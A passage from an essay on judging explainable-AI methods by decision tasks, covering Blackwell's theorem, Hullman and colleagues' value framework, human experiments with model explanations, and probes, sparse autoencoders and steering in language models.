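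*p*(*w* | *s*) = Σ *q*(*w* | *v*) · *p*(*v* | *s*) for every state *s*,

where the sum runs over the values of *V*. According to Blackwell's theorem, *V* is at least as good as *W* for every decision problem exactly when *W* is a garbling of *V*.

One direction of this is easy to prove. A person who sees *V* can garble it herself and then act as she would have on seeing *W*, so she can always match the score that *W* allows. The converse is much harder. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proved it only for problems with two states and left the general question open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the general result that also covered signals with infinitely many possible values. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof. The converse matters here because it implies that if *W* is not a garbling of *V*,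 then *W* gives a strictly higher payoff in some decision problem with some prior probabilities. So when neither signal is a garbling of the other, which one gives the higher payoff depends on the decision problem.

Neither the A-explanation nor the C-explanation can be produced from the other. The engineer with the A-explanation sees "not A" whether the fault is B or C. However she relabels or randomises that result, the output will have the same probabilities under B as under C. The C-explanation gives different results under B and C, so she can't produce it from the A-explanation. The same argument with A and C swapped shows that she can't produce the A-explanation from the C-explanation. Therefore, no ranking of the two can hold for all tasks, which is the middle claim from the first section.

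Other pairs do have a ranking. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* works through one, and we can imagine that its probabilities describe a warning about a fault. When the fault is present, the warning is high 60% of the time, medium 30% and low 10%. When the fault is absent, the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. A coarser warning replaces each medium with high or low by tossing a coin, so it is high 75% of the time when the fault is present and 25% when it is absent.

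The coarser warning is a garbling of the detailed one, so it can't be better for any task, though it can be as good. If the fault is present half the time and the engineer only wants to be right as often as possible, either warning makes her right 75% of the time. If missing a fault costs 4 and a needless repair costs 1, she should repair whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 20%. The coarse warning never brings that probability below 25%, so she always repairs, at an average cost of 0.5. A low reading of the detailed warning brings it down to 14%, so she can skip the repair, and her average cost falls to 0.4. We can therefore rank the two warnings without naming a task, but we need a task to measure how much better the detailed one is.

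Some explanations can be ranked this way. For an ideal reader, a complete list of feature contributions is at least as good as the same list with rounded numbers, or with only the top three entries. An attribution and a counterfactual usually can't be ranked, because a reader given one couldn't work out the other. Even where a ranking exists, it applies only to readers who can reduce the fuller explanation to the other one themselves, so a refused applicant might do better with the short list.

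### What an ideal reasoner gains from an explanation

Hullman and colleagues prove a result, Proposition 1 in the revised paper, that makes this gap between ideal and real readers hard to ignore. Let *X* be the inputs for a case, *Ŷ* the model's prediction, and *Z* an explanation that is a fixed function of *X* and *Ŷ*. Then

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

An ideal reasoner who already has the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation, because she could have worked it out herself. It can't make her decisions worse either, because she can ignore it. In Blackwell's terms, her information with the explanation and her information without it are garblings of each other. The prediction adds nothing to the inputs for the same reason.

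Suppose a loan officer has to decide whether to lend without knowing whether the applicant will repay. An ideal loan officer knows how often people with exactly this file repay, so it makes no difference to her that the model attributed four points to a short credit history. Hullman's blog post *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* concludes that the upper limit on performance depends on the task, not the method, and that no attribution or visualisation can raise it.

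The proof assumes that, given the inputs and the prediction, the explanation doesn't depend on the true state. This is reasonable if the state is a fact about an applicant or a patient, but it can fail if the state is a fact about the model. Suppose two loan models both return 14% for the same applicant, one because of the applicant's late payments and the other because of the applicant's debt ratio. An auditor who doesn't know which model the bank is using can't tell from the file and the prediction, but an accurate attribution would show her, so even an ideal auditor would gain from it. The proposition also doesn't cover the engineer with three possible faults, and it generally doesn't cover an audit of how someone trained a language model, which is one of the revised paper's own demonstrations. Hullman's conclusion about the upper limit is too broad for cases like these, because a method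 can add information that the inputs and prediction for a single case don't contain.

Where the proposition does apply, an explanation can help only because people fall short of the ideal. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) discusses encryption as an extreme example. An encrypted text keeps all of its information, and a reader with unlimited computing power loses nothing, but everyone else needs it decrypted first. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to define a measure that counts only the information an observer can extract with a given set of prediction rules. Processing can increase this usable information, although it can never increase information in the ordinary sense. A loan file with hundreds of entries is a little like an encrypted text because it contains information that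 people can't easily extract, and a good explanation makes some of that information usable.

Hullman and colleagues describe three ways of falling short:

- A misinformed person gets a blurred version of what the inputs imply. A list of important features may help her if it is easier to interpret than the full file.
- A misoptimising person has the right beliefs but often fails to choose the best action, for lack of time or attention. She might compare the listed features with her own sense of what matters, and follow the prediction when they agree.
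- An uninformed person has no idea how the inputs or the predictions relate to the outcome. She can't judge whether an attribution is sensible, so she gains only from an explanation that tells her something about the state directly, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

A new loan officer could thus learn nothing from an attribution that helps an experienced colleague with the same file and the same decision to make. Hullman and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes an explanation method should supply both a task and a model of how users will use the method. The proposition gives a strong reason to agree, because the value of every explanation of this kind is zero if we specify the actions, states, utility and data but not the user's limits.

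### Three values of an explanation

The framework has three measures, which compare an ideal reasoner's scores with those of real people.

The *theoretical value*, *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), is the most anyone could gain from the information about each case, compared with knowing only how common each state is.

The *complementary value*, *R*(*X*) − *R*(*H*), is how much people could still gain, where *H* stands for the decisions they make without the explanation. Researchers find *R*(*H*) by giving the ideal reasoner those decisions instead of the inputs and seeing how well she could do with them.

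The *behavioural value* of an explanation is *B* − *B*₀, where *B* is the average score of real people who have the explanation and *B*₀ is the average score of people who have everything except the explanation. Researchers estimate it with a randomised experiment.

For example, suppose an engineer reviews refused applications and has to decide whether a data fault caused each refusal. Faults caused half of them, and each file contains enough information to tell. An ideal reasoner is right every time with the files and half the time without them, so the theoretical value is 0.5. The engineer notices the decisive entries in one file out of five and guesses on the rest, so she is right 60% of the time. An ideal reasoner who saw only her answers could do no better than copy them, so the complementary value is 0.4. When an attribution puts account history at the top, she notices the decisive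 entries in three files out of five and is right 80% of the time. The behavioural value is therefore 0.2, half the complementary value.

The complementary value depends on how much information people's decisions contain, not on how good the decisions are. If the engineer were wrong 80% of the time, the ideal reasoner would reverse all her answers and be right 80% of the time, leaving a complementary value of only 0.2. An explanation that made her right every time would have a behavioural value of 0.8, which is higher than both the complementary value and the theoretical value of 0.5. Hullman and colleagues regard a behavioural value above the theoretical one as a sign of a badly designed task, because it arises only when people initially do worse than the best uninformed guess, and telling them how common each state is would already help.

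Neither the theoretical nor the complementary value depends on the explanation *Z*, so they can't rank two methods on the same task. They show whether the task is a useful test. If even perfect use of the files would hardly improve decisions, an experiment in which an explanation makes no difference reveals little about the explanation. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend calculating both values before paying for an experiment, then comparing the behavioural value with both. They apply this approach to earlier studies of people using explanations.

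The revised paper also divides the theoretical value into the part that an ideal reasoner could get from the explanation alone, *R*(*Z*) − *R*(∅), and the rest. The first part does differ between methods, and the table of faults gives it for the A-explanation and the C-explanation. But when people can also see the inputs, an explanation can be useful even if this part is zero. For example, a note that the model is often wrong about young applicants is the same for every case, so by itself it gives no information about which applicants will repay. It could still improve a loan officer's decisions by making her read young applicants' files more carefully. Ranking methods for people who have other information therefore requires either the behavioural value or a model of users that experiments support.

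A behavioural value is also hard to interpret unless participants know how the researchers will score their answers. Hullman complains that researchers often give participants no scoring rule, or give them one and use a different one in the analysis. If an engineer believes that missing a fault is much worse than a false alarm, she will raise many false alarms. Researchers who count only correct answers will see a poor result that the explanation did not cause.

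### A biopsy decision

In one example that Hullman and colleagues calculate, a doctor decides whether a patient should have a biopsy. She scores 1 for a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a patient without it, and 0.5 for no biopsy. If she never orders a biopsy, she scores 0.5 without examining any patients.

The researchers used a collection of chest X-rays and hospital records. They identified patients with heart dysfunction from two blood tests, using cutoffs from medical guidelines. The researchers trained a model to predict heart dysfunction from the X-rays and produced several kinds of explanation, including LIME, SHAP and similar past cases. They derived the human decisions by applying a rule-based classifier to findings in the radiologists' reports, such as an enlarged heart.

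The complementary value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the 0.5 that a doctor scores by never ordering a biopsy. The theoretical value must be at least as large, since an ideal reasoner can't do worse with the human decisions than with nothing. So better use of the patient information could improve decisions. However, the explanations on their own added little to the information already in the human decisions. If they helped doctors at all, it would be by helping them see more in the X-rays, which only an experiment could test.

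In this example, radiologists wrote the reports, but a rule made the biopsy decisions from them, so 0.12 is the room for improvement over that rule. A radiologist who also considered things she didn't write down might have less room to improve.

The scores are debatable too. When the 2025 version introduces the example, it gives 0 for a biopsy on an ill patient, −100 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, and −10 for no biopsy. On that scale, a needless biopsy loses 90 points compared with the right choice and a missed disease loses 10, so the doctor should order a biopsy only if the disease is more than 90% likely. The calculation uses different scores, under which either mistake loses 0.5 and the cutoff is 50%. An X-ray that raises the probability from 40% to 70% should therefore change her decision under the calculation's scores but not under the first set. Many doctors would reject both sets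 because they think missing a serious disease is worse than an unnecessary test.

Finally, the ideal reasoner's score is only an estimate. Every X-ray is different, so a reasoner who learned from individual images would match each one to its known outcome and appear to be right every time. Hullman and colleagues therefore put similar images into groups and let the reasoner see only the group. They look for the grouping that gives her the highest score, provided that she scores less than 0.01 higher on the cases used to learn the probabilities than on the remaining cases. But a radiologist who sees the actual image might notice something that the grouping discards, so the estimate is no longer an upper limit on the radiologist's score. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend that experiments show participants the grouped information, though they concede that the limit might still not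 hold if the model and the explanations had used the original images. It is also hard to see how a radiologist could make a diagnosis from a composite of many people's X-rays.

### When the utility function is unknown

Sometimes the question is clear but nobody can settle how bad each mistake would be. In Hullman and colleagues' example, doctors penalise a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. Hullman and colleagues suggest calculating the explanation's value for a whole class of utility functions instead of one.

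With two states, such as ill and healthy, it is enough to consider yes-or-no decisions. Each has a threshold μ, the probability of illness above which the doctor acts. If one signal is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for every decision, by Blackwell's theorem. (This shortcut doesn't work for three or more states, so it couldn't replace the argument about the three faults.)

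Often neither signal passes. Suppose half of all patients are ill. A confirming test is positive for 60% of ill patients and never for healthy ones. An excluding test is negative for 60% of healthy patients and never for ill ones. A positive confirming test means the patient is certainly ill, while a negative one leaves a 29% chance of illness. A negative excluding test means the patient is certainly healthy, while a positive one leaves a 71% chance of illness. A doctor who treats anyone above 20% has no use for the confirming test, because she would treat whatever the result. A doctor who treats only above 80% has no use for the excluding test. At a threshold of 50%, both tests lead to the right choice 80% of the time. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) draws the same conclusion about medical classification, that without Blackwell's relation "there is no context-free ranking".

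For such cases Hullman and colleagues propose a worst-case analysis, which takes the lowest value of a signal over all thresholds:

min over μ of [ *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) ].

The minimum, as they define it, includes a threshold of zero. At that threshold the doctor loses nothing by treating everybody, so even a perfect test has no value, and the worst-case value of every signal is zero. Leaving out zero itself doesn't help, because the value of a perfect test approaches zero as the threshold does. The method works only if we restrict the range of thresholds. If we know that the threshold lies between 10% and 50%, the worst-case value on their scale of 0 to 1 is about 0.03 for the excluding test and zero for the confirming test. So we can rank the two tests without an exact utility function, but we still have to say roughly how the doctor weighs her mistakes.

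### What someone has to supply

To apply the framework, someone has to specify the states and the utility function and find data in which the true state is known. Some goals may have no definable true state, which would make the framework unusable for them.

Even when the state is clear, the utility formula can omit what matters most to the person. For a refused loan applicant, Hullman and colleagues suggest a utility of minus the squared gap between the output she wants and the output the model would give if she made a certain change. By this measure, extending her credit history by fifteen years could score as well as paying off a small debt. They mention an alternative in which the applicant also considers the effort involved. For a developer who wants to know what concepts a model has learned, they say the utility could reward either the number of distinct concepts she identifies or the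 later improvement in the model. They call both valid, but find the improvement more compelling evidence of an explanation's value in practice. The framework doesn't determine which to use, and Hullman accepts in her post that somebody still has to choose a decision problem.

Writing the choice down makes it easier to criticise. In another of the 2025 examples, a practitioner selects features to train the most accurate model, but the printed utility, surely by mistake, is the negative of the model's accuracy on new data, so the least accurate model would get the best score. A reader can spot this error in a formula, but might never find a similar one in a paper whose only stated goal was to help practitioners understand their features.

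Readers of *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman's blog post about the paper, raised a deeper objection. One imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation, for reasons beyond her own chance of regret. Her score on the counsellor's measure would fall, but the explanation might still have served her well. Another reader noted that a radiologist who is legally responsible for her decisions may sensibly avoid a tool she can't review, even an accurate one. An explanation could then be worth having because it persuades her to use the tool.

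The framework can handle the radiologist's case if her possible actions include whether to use the tool and the utility function includes her liability. The student's case is harder. We could include her indignation in the utility function, but she and the designer may not have known it was relevant until she read the explanation. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover misspecified decision problems.

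## Experiments in which people use explanations

An ideal reasoner often gains nothing from an explanation, so we need experiments to find out whether people do. Experiments can also test the middle claim directly, by checking whether the ranking of two explanations reverses when the task, the users or the metric changes.

Measuring how an explanation affects people's decisions requires a comparison group that sees everything except the explanation, and some studies have lacked one. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe an earlier study in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The doctors did better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than they did unaided. But the study did not test the predictions without the explanations,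 so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

### Predicting a model and correcting its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. With one exception, the two models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment in the tests, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

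In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, most participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group worked without a model. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions (*p* < 0.001), but they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights (*p* = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate on average, because the model was better at pricing those apartments than the people using it.

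The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but people without a model gave lower estimates. People who saw the model's weights gave estimates closer to its inflated price than people who didn't (*p* = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

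One possible reason is that people who could predict the model well had just written down its inflated price, which influenced their own estimate. People who couldn't see the weights apparently expected the model to allow for the odd layout, so they wrote down a lower price. But the fourth experiment, with 800 people, didn't ask them to predict the model's price, and seeing the weights still made them correct the model less (*p* < 0.001). This experiment used only the two-feature model, so it isolates the effect of showing the weights. Showing the weights makes this model easier to predict but makes people correct its mistakes less, so which presentation is better depends on the metric.

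The effect of showing people the model's weights also depends on the context. When a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, showing the weights no longer made a significant difference. It also made no significant difference in the third experiment, where 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distract people from the apartment itself. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model, following it and estimating ordinary prices, although the researchers had not planned to test this.

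*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) changed the task instead of the metric. People saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI misjudged a quarter of the meals. Its explanations were either four photographs of meals it considered similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

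| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Making one's own decision** | | |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

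The people predicting the AI preferred and trusted the similar meals, while those making their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredients. Ratings reversed with the task more than in the experiments by Vasilyeva and colleagues. Accuracy did not reverse, because the two explanations tied in the prediction task. In the decision task, accuracy differed significantly only when the AI was wrong (*p* = 0.01), and in those cases people did better with the similar meals, even though they preferred the ingredients.

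Which explanation leads to more correct decisions overall depends on how often the AI errs. If we take the accuracies in the table at face value, similar meals lead to more correct decisions than ingredients only when the AI is wrong more than one time in six. This is only an illustration, because the three-point difference when the AI was right was not statistically significant, and people might behave differently with a more reliable AI.

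Taken together, the two kinds of explanation did help. People were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with its advice alone, and 74% with advice and explanations (*p* = 0.02 for the difference between the last two). The groups without explanations had fewer than twenty people each, but Buçinca and colleagues report that repeating both experiments gave the same main results.

They attribute the change in preferences to attention. People have to study the AI's explanations to predict it, but can skim them when making their own decisions. In a further study, eleven people thought aloud while making their own decisions, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, like the people in the prediction task. Eleven people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the idea that thinking aloud made them study the explanations.

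### Six methods in three settings

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested one set of attribution methods in three settings, with 1,150 people recruited online. One model told huskies from wolves by the background of the image, and people had to discover this bias. Another sorted leaves into two botanical families that laypeople cannot easily tell apart. A third often confused two species of fox, and the explanations were supposed to help people understand its failures.

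In each setting, about thirty people per method studied fifteen images with the model's answers and explanations. They then predicted the model's answers for new images without seeing explanations. The table gives their accuracy divided by that of people who had studied the same images without explanations, so a score of 1 means the method made no difference. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement. Grad-CAM highlights regions of an image using the later layers of a network, and the control is a map of visually striking regions made without using the model.

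| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The gradient moves from joint last among the six methods for huskies and wolves to joint first for leaves. This change is weaker support for the middle claim than it seems, because five of the six methods scored between 1.10 and 1.13 on leaves, and with thirty people per method such small gaps could easily be chance. The significance tests also compared each method with no explanation, not with the other methods. A method can pass such a test in one setting and narrowly fail it in another without becoming less useful.

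The evidence is better that the methods as a group help more in some settings than in others. Explanations helped people predict the model's output in the first two settings, but no method helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because an attribution shows which part of an image influenced the output, but not which features of that part mattered. For example, highlighting an ear doesn't show whether its shape, size or colour matters. They found that the methods helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

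They also compared usefulness with a standard test of faithfulness, which removes the pixels an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. More faithful methods were no more useful, and if anything slightly less so. This further supports the premise that no property defined without a task tracks usefulness across purposes, but the evidence is limited to six methods and one kind of faithfulness test.

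The data and the model changed between the three settings, but the end-task was always to predict the model's output. Someone who can predict that the model will call any animal in the snow a wolf has probably found its bias. But someone who can predict how a model sorts leaves may not have learned to sort them herself.

### Fraud analysts and the cost of their mistakes

In two studies, the same three professional analysts reviewed real purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model gives every purchase a risk score, and analysts review the purchases with inconclusive scores. The earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), compared SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions. The analysts reviewed 200 purchases with only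 the transaction data, 200 with the model's score as well, and 300 with each kind of explanation added.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study in a setting closer to the analysts' ordinary work. They kept the true fraud rate of 15%, whereas half of the purchases in the earlier study were fraudulent. They let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 purchases for each condition. They also added two sham explanations, one listing features chosen at random and the other listing irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

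The researchers measured the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would cost, rather than relying on accuracy. They estimated that a missed fraud costs the retailer three times the value of the purchase, and that blocking a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value, because the customer may not try again and may shop elsewhere in future.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
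|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
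| Data, score and irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In the 2022 study, LIME came first by accuracy and last by revenue. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose analysts review 1,000 purchases of equal value, 150 of them fraudulent, with the error rates from the study. With the score alone, they miss 76 frauds and block 102 legitimate purchases, making 178 mistakes that cost as much as 310 purchases. With LIME, they make only 160 mistakes, missing 92 frauds and blocking 68 legitimate purchases, but those mistakes cost as much as 330 purchases.

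However, the differences between LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter in accuracy and lost revenue were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that their ranking depends on the metric. In the 2021 study, the three methods differed significantly only in speed, with TreeInterpreter the fastest. In 2022, none of them significantly improved decisions compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower.

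The two studies show a clearer reversal in the effect of the score than in the effect of the explanations. Adding the score to the transaction data lowered accuracy by eleven points in 2021 (*p* = 0.08, which Jesus and colleagues counted as significant) and raised it by almost six in 2022 (*p* = 0.03). A difference in metric cannot explain this, because both figures measure accuracy. The higher fraud rate in 2021 may have misled analysts who expected most purchases to be legitimate, but several other conditions also differed between the studies. In both studies the analysts saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice could account for some of the differences within each study.

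The analysts' opinions were no better as a guide, since good ratings did not correspond to better decisions in either study. In 2021 they rated LIME lowest for helping them to decide faster. In 2022 they were sure of their decisions 36% of the time with LIME, more than with any other explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone. They were answering different questions in the two studies, so these results do not strictly contradict each other.

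### Random highlights and the truth of an explanation

In the apartment experiments, seeing the model's actual weights made people worse at correcting its mistakes. Conversely, an explanation with no truth in it can improve people's decisions.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments to estimate the behavioural value of several explanations, which here means how much they raised people's accuracy. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words according to LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Showing two similar reviews raised it by 8 points (4 to 11), and highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points (3 to 10).

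Random highlights contain no information about the model or the review, so at most the remaining 0.03 of LIME's gain seems to come from which words it picked out. Even this could be chance. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. (It would be narrower if both gains came from a comparison with the same group of people.)

The gain most likely came about because people also saw the AI's prediction, and highlights of any kind made it look better supported. People were poor at spotting deception by themselves, so following a reasonably accurate AI more often would have made them right more often. That might be enough for a company that only wants fewer deceptive reviews on its site. But the benefit lasts only as long as the AI stays accurate. If deceptive reviewers changed their style and the AI began to fail, random highlights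 would not help people notice, and might lead them to follow its mistakes.

A gain on the end-task therefore shows that an explanation helped these people in these conditions, but not that it is true, or even that its content helped. The definition given by Dhurandhar and colleagues requires only that the recipient perform better, so random highlights that improved performance would count as making the model interpretable. Including a group with sham explanations can show whether the content matters. It apparently did not matter for the fraud analysts, who lost 9.0% of revenue with random features and between 9.7% and 11.6% with genuine explanations. They could tell that something was wrong with the sham explanations and reported less confidence in their decisions, but performed about as well. However, sham explanations don't always help. In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, the control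 map brought no significant improvement in any setting.

An explanation can also fail to improve people's decisions without being false. In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The effects of four kinds of explanation, one of them written by experts, ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. The largest loss came from explaining both possible answers for beer reviews (95% interval −0.03 to −0.01). Guo and colleagues found that most of these explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions lacked, so even a perfectly accurate one would have added little. The difference between the deception and sentiment results shows how much an explanation's value depends on the task. However, the two experiments used different explanations, so they can't show whether the ranking of explanations changes between tasks.

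### Results across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. There are more effect sizes than experiments because many of the experiments had several conditions. The papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and each reported how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. Guo and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as finding that explanations did not significantly improve decisions made with AI, though they describe the 370 effect sizes as 370 studies.

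Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses them in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Experiments with explanations did not differ significantly from those without on either comparison.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem, because the experiments being compared also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The results varied far more than chance would produce, so explanations could help in some settings and harm in others even though the average difference is near zero. People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were more skilled than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more skilled (*g* = −0.54).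 In one group of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. With its help, people classifying birds improved from 81% to 90%. People detecting fake hotel reviews improved from 55% to 69%, but would have reached 73% by copying the AI every time.

The type of participant made no significant difference either, but this is again a comparison between experiments. None of the experiments described above gave the same explanations and the same task to two kinds of user, so they provide much less evidence about whether the best explanation depends on the user than about whether it depends on the task or the metric.

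*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers to see whether participants had a chance to learn. In a typical experiment, people made about thirty decisions in one session, with no practice, and never found out whether they had been right. Only ten papers had conditions that gave people the correct answer after each decision.

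When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimated effect was positive, but the interval included zero (*g* = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference in experiments without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

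If they are right, the same explanation could be worthless to someone in her first hour with a model and valuable after she has spent a month seeing how its predictions turned out. But only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. The measure also doesn't estimate the explanation's behavioural value, because it compares people and AI working together against whichever does better alone, not against the same people and AI without the explanation.

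The 2026 reanalysis covers older experiments, so it can't show whether the same pattern holds for explanations written by current language models. These explanations may give people specific claims to check against what they know, but people may also agree with them just because they sound reasonable, much as they seem to have done with random highlights. An experiment to separate these effects would need cases in which the model is wrong, and a group shown equally fluent explanations that are unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

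## Judging explanations of language models by tasks

The experiments in the previous section mostly gave people explanations of single predictions. Research on language models, the networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, more often tries to explain what happens inside the network. These explanations usually go to researchers or other programs, whose end-tasks include detecting a concept, changing the model's behaviour, and finding out what somebody trained the model to do.

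### Looking inside a language model

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers at every layer. Researchers use these lists, called activations, in several ways.

- A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read one chosen property from the activations, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE), introduced in the first section, rewrites each activation as a few labelled features. Unlike a probe, it looks for properties that nobody chose in advance.
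- A circuit is a small part of the network that can reproduce some behaviour of the whole. Researchers look for one by switching parts off or swapping their activations and watching the output.
- Steering means changing the activations while the model writes, for instance to make it mention a concept more often.

In one common version, training an SAE means minimising

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (total feature activity),

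where *x* is the activation, *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises using many features. Researchers long compared SAEs by the reconstruction error and the number of active features. Training produces both numbers anyway, and nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model to compare with. They also checked whether the features were readable. A feature that responds to legal language and nothing else looks like something the model has learned.

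These measures are not tied to an end-task, and they can also fail to show whether an SAE has found the true features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which SAEs that did well on reconstruction and sparsity detected only a small subset of those features. Even a true and readable feature may be of little use to someone who wants to detect a concept or change what the model writes.

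### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the same methods on both tasks, using two of Google's Gemma models and hundreds of concepts. In the detection task, a method had to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, and was scored by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the steering task, a method had to make the model's answers involve the concept while still following the instructions and reading fluently. Another language model scored these answers from 0 to 2.

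A linear probe beat the SAE features at detection, about 0.94 to 0.70, but the SAE features beat the probe at steering, about 0.17 to 0.10. This reversal proves the middle claim, that no single ranking of methods holds for all tasks. It has little practical importance, however, because both methods steered so badly that nobody would choose either. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept scored about 0.89 for steering, and prompting also beat the SAE features at detection. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench as showing that prompting and fine-tuning (further training) often outperform interpretability methods for steering.

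The poor steering may be partly because a feature's label describes the texts that activate it, not how amplifying it changes the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that selecting features by their effect on the output made steering with SAEs two to three times as effective. A fair ranking of methods for a task therefore requires selecting each method's features for that task.

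In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried SAEs on the more practical problem of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did this almost perfectly. Probes that could use only a few SAE features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The result is fair evidence against using SAEs to detect something that researchers can already name and have labelled examples of. Probes need those examples, so the comparison doesn't cover searching for properties that nobody has thought of.

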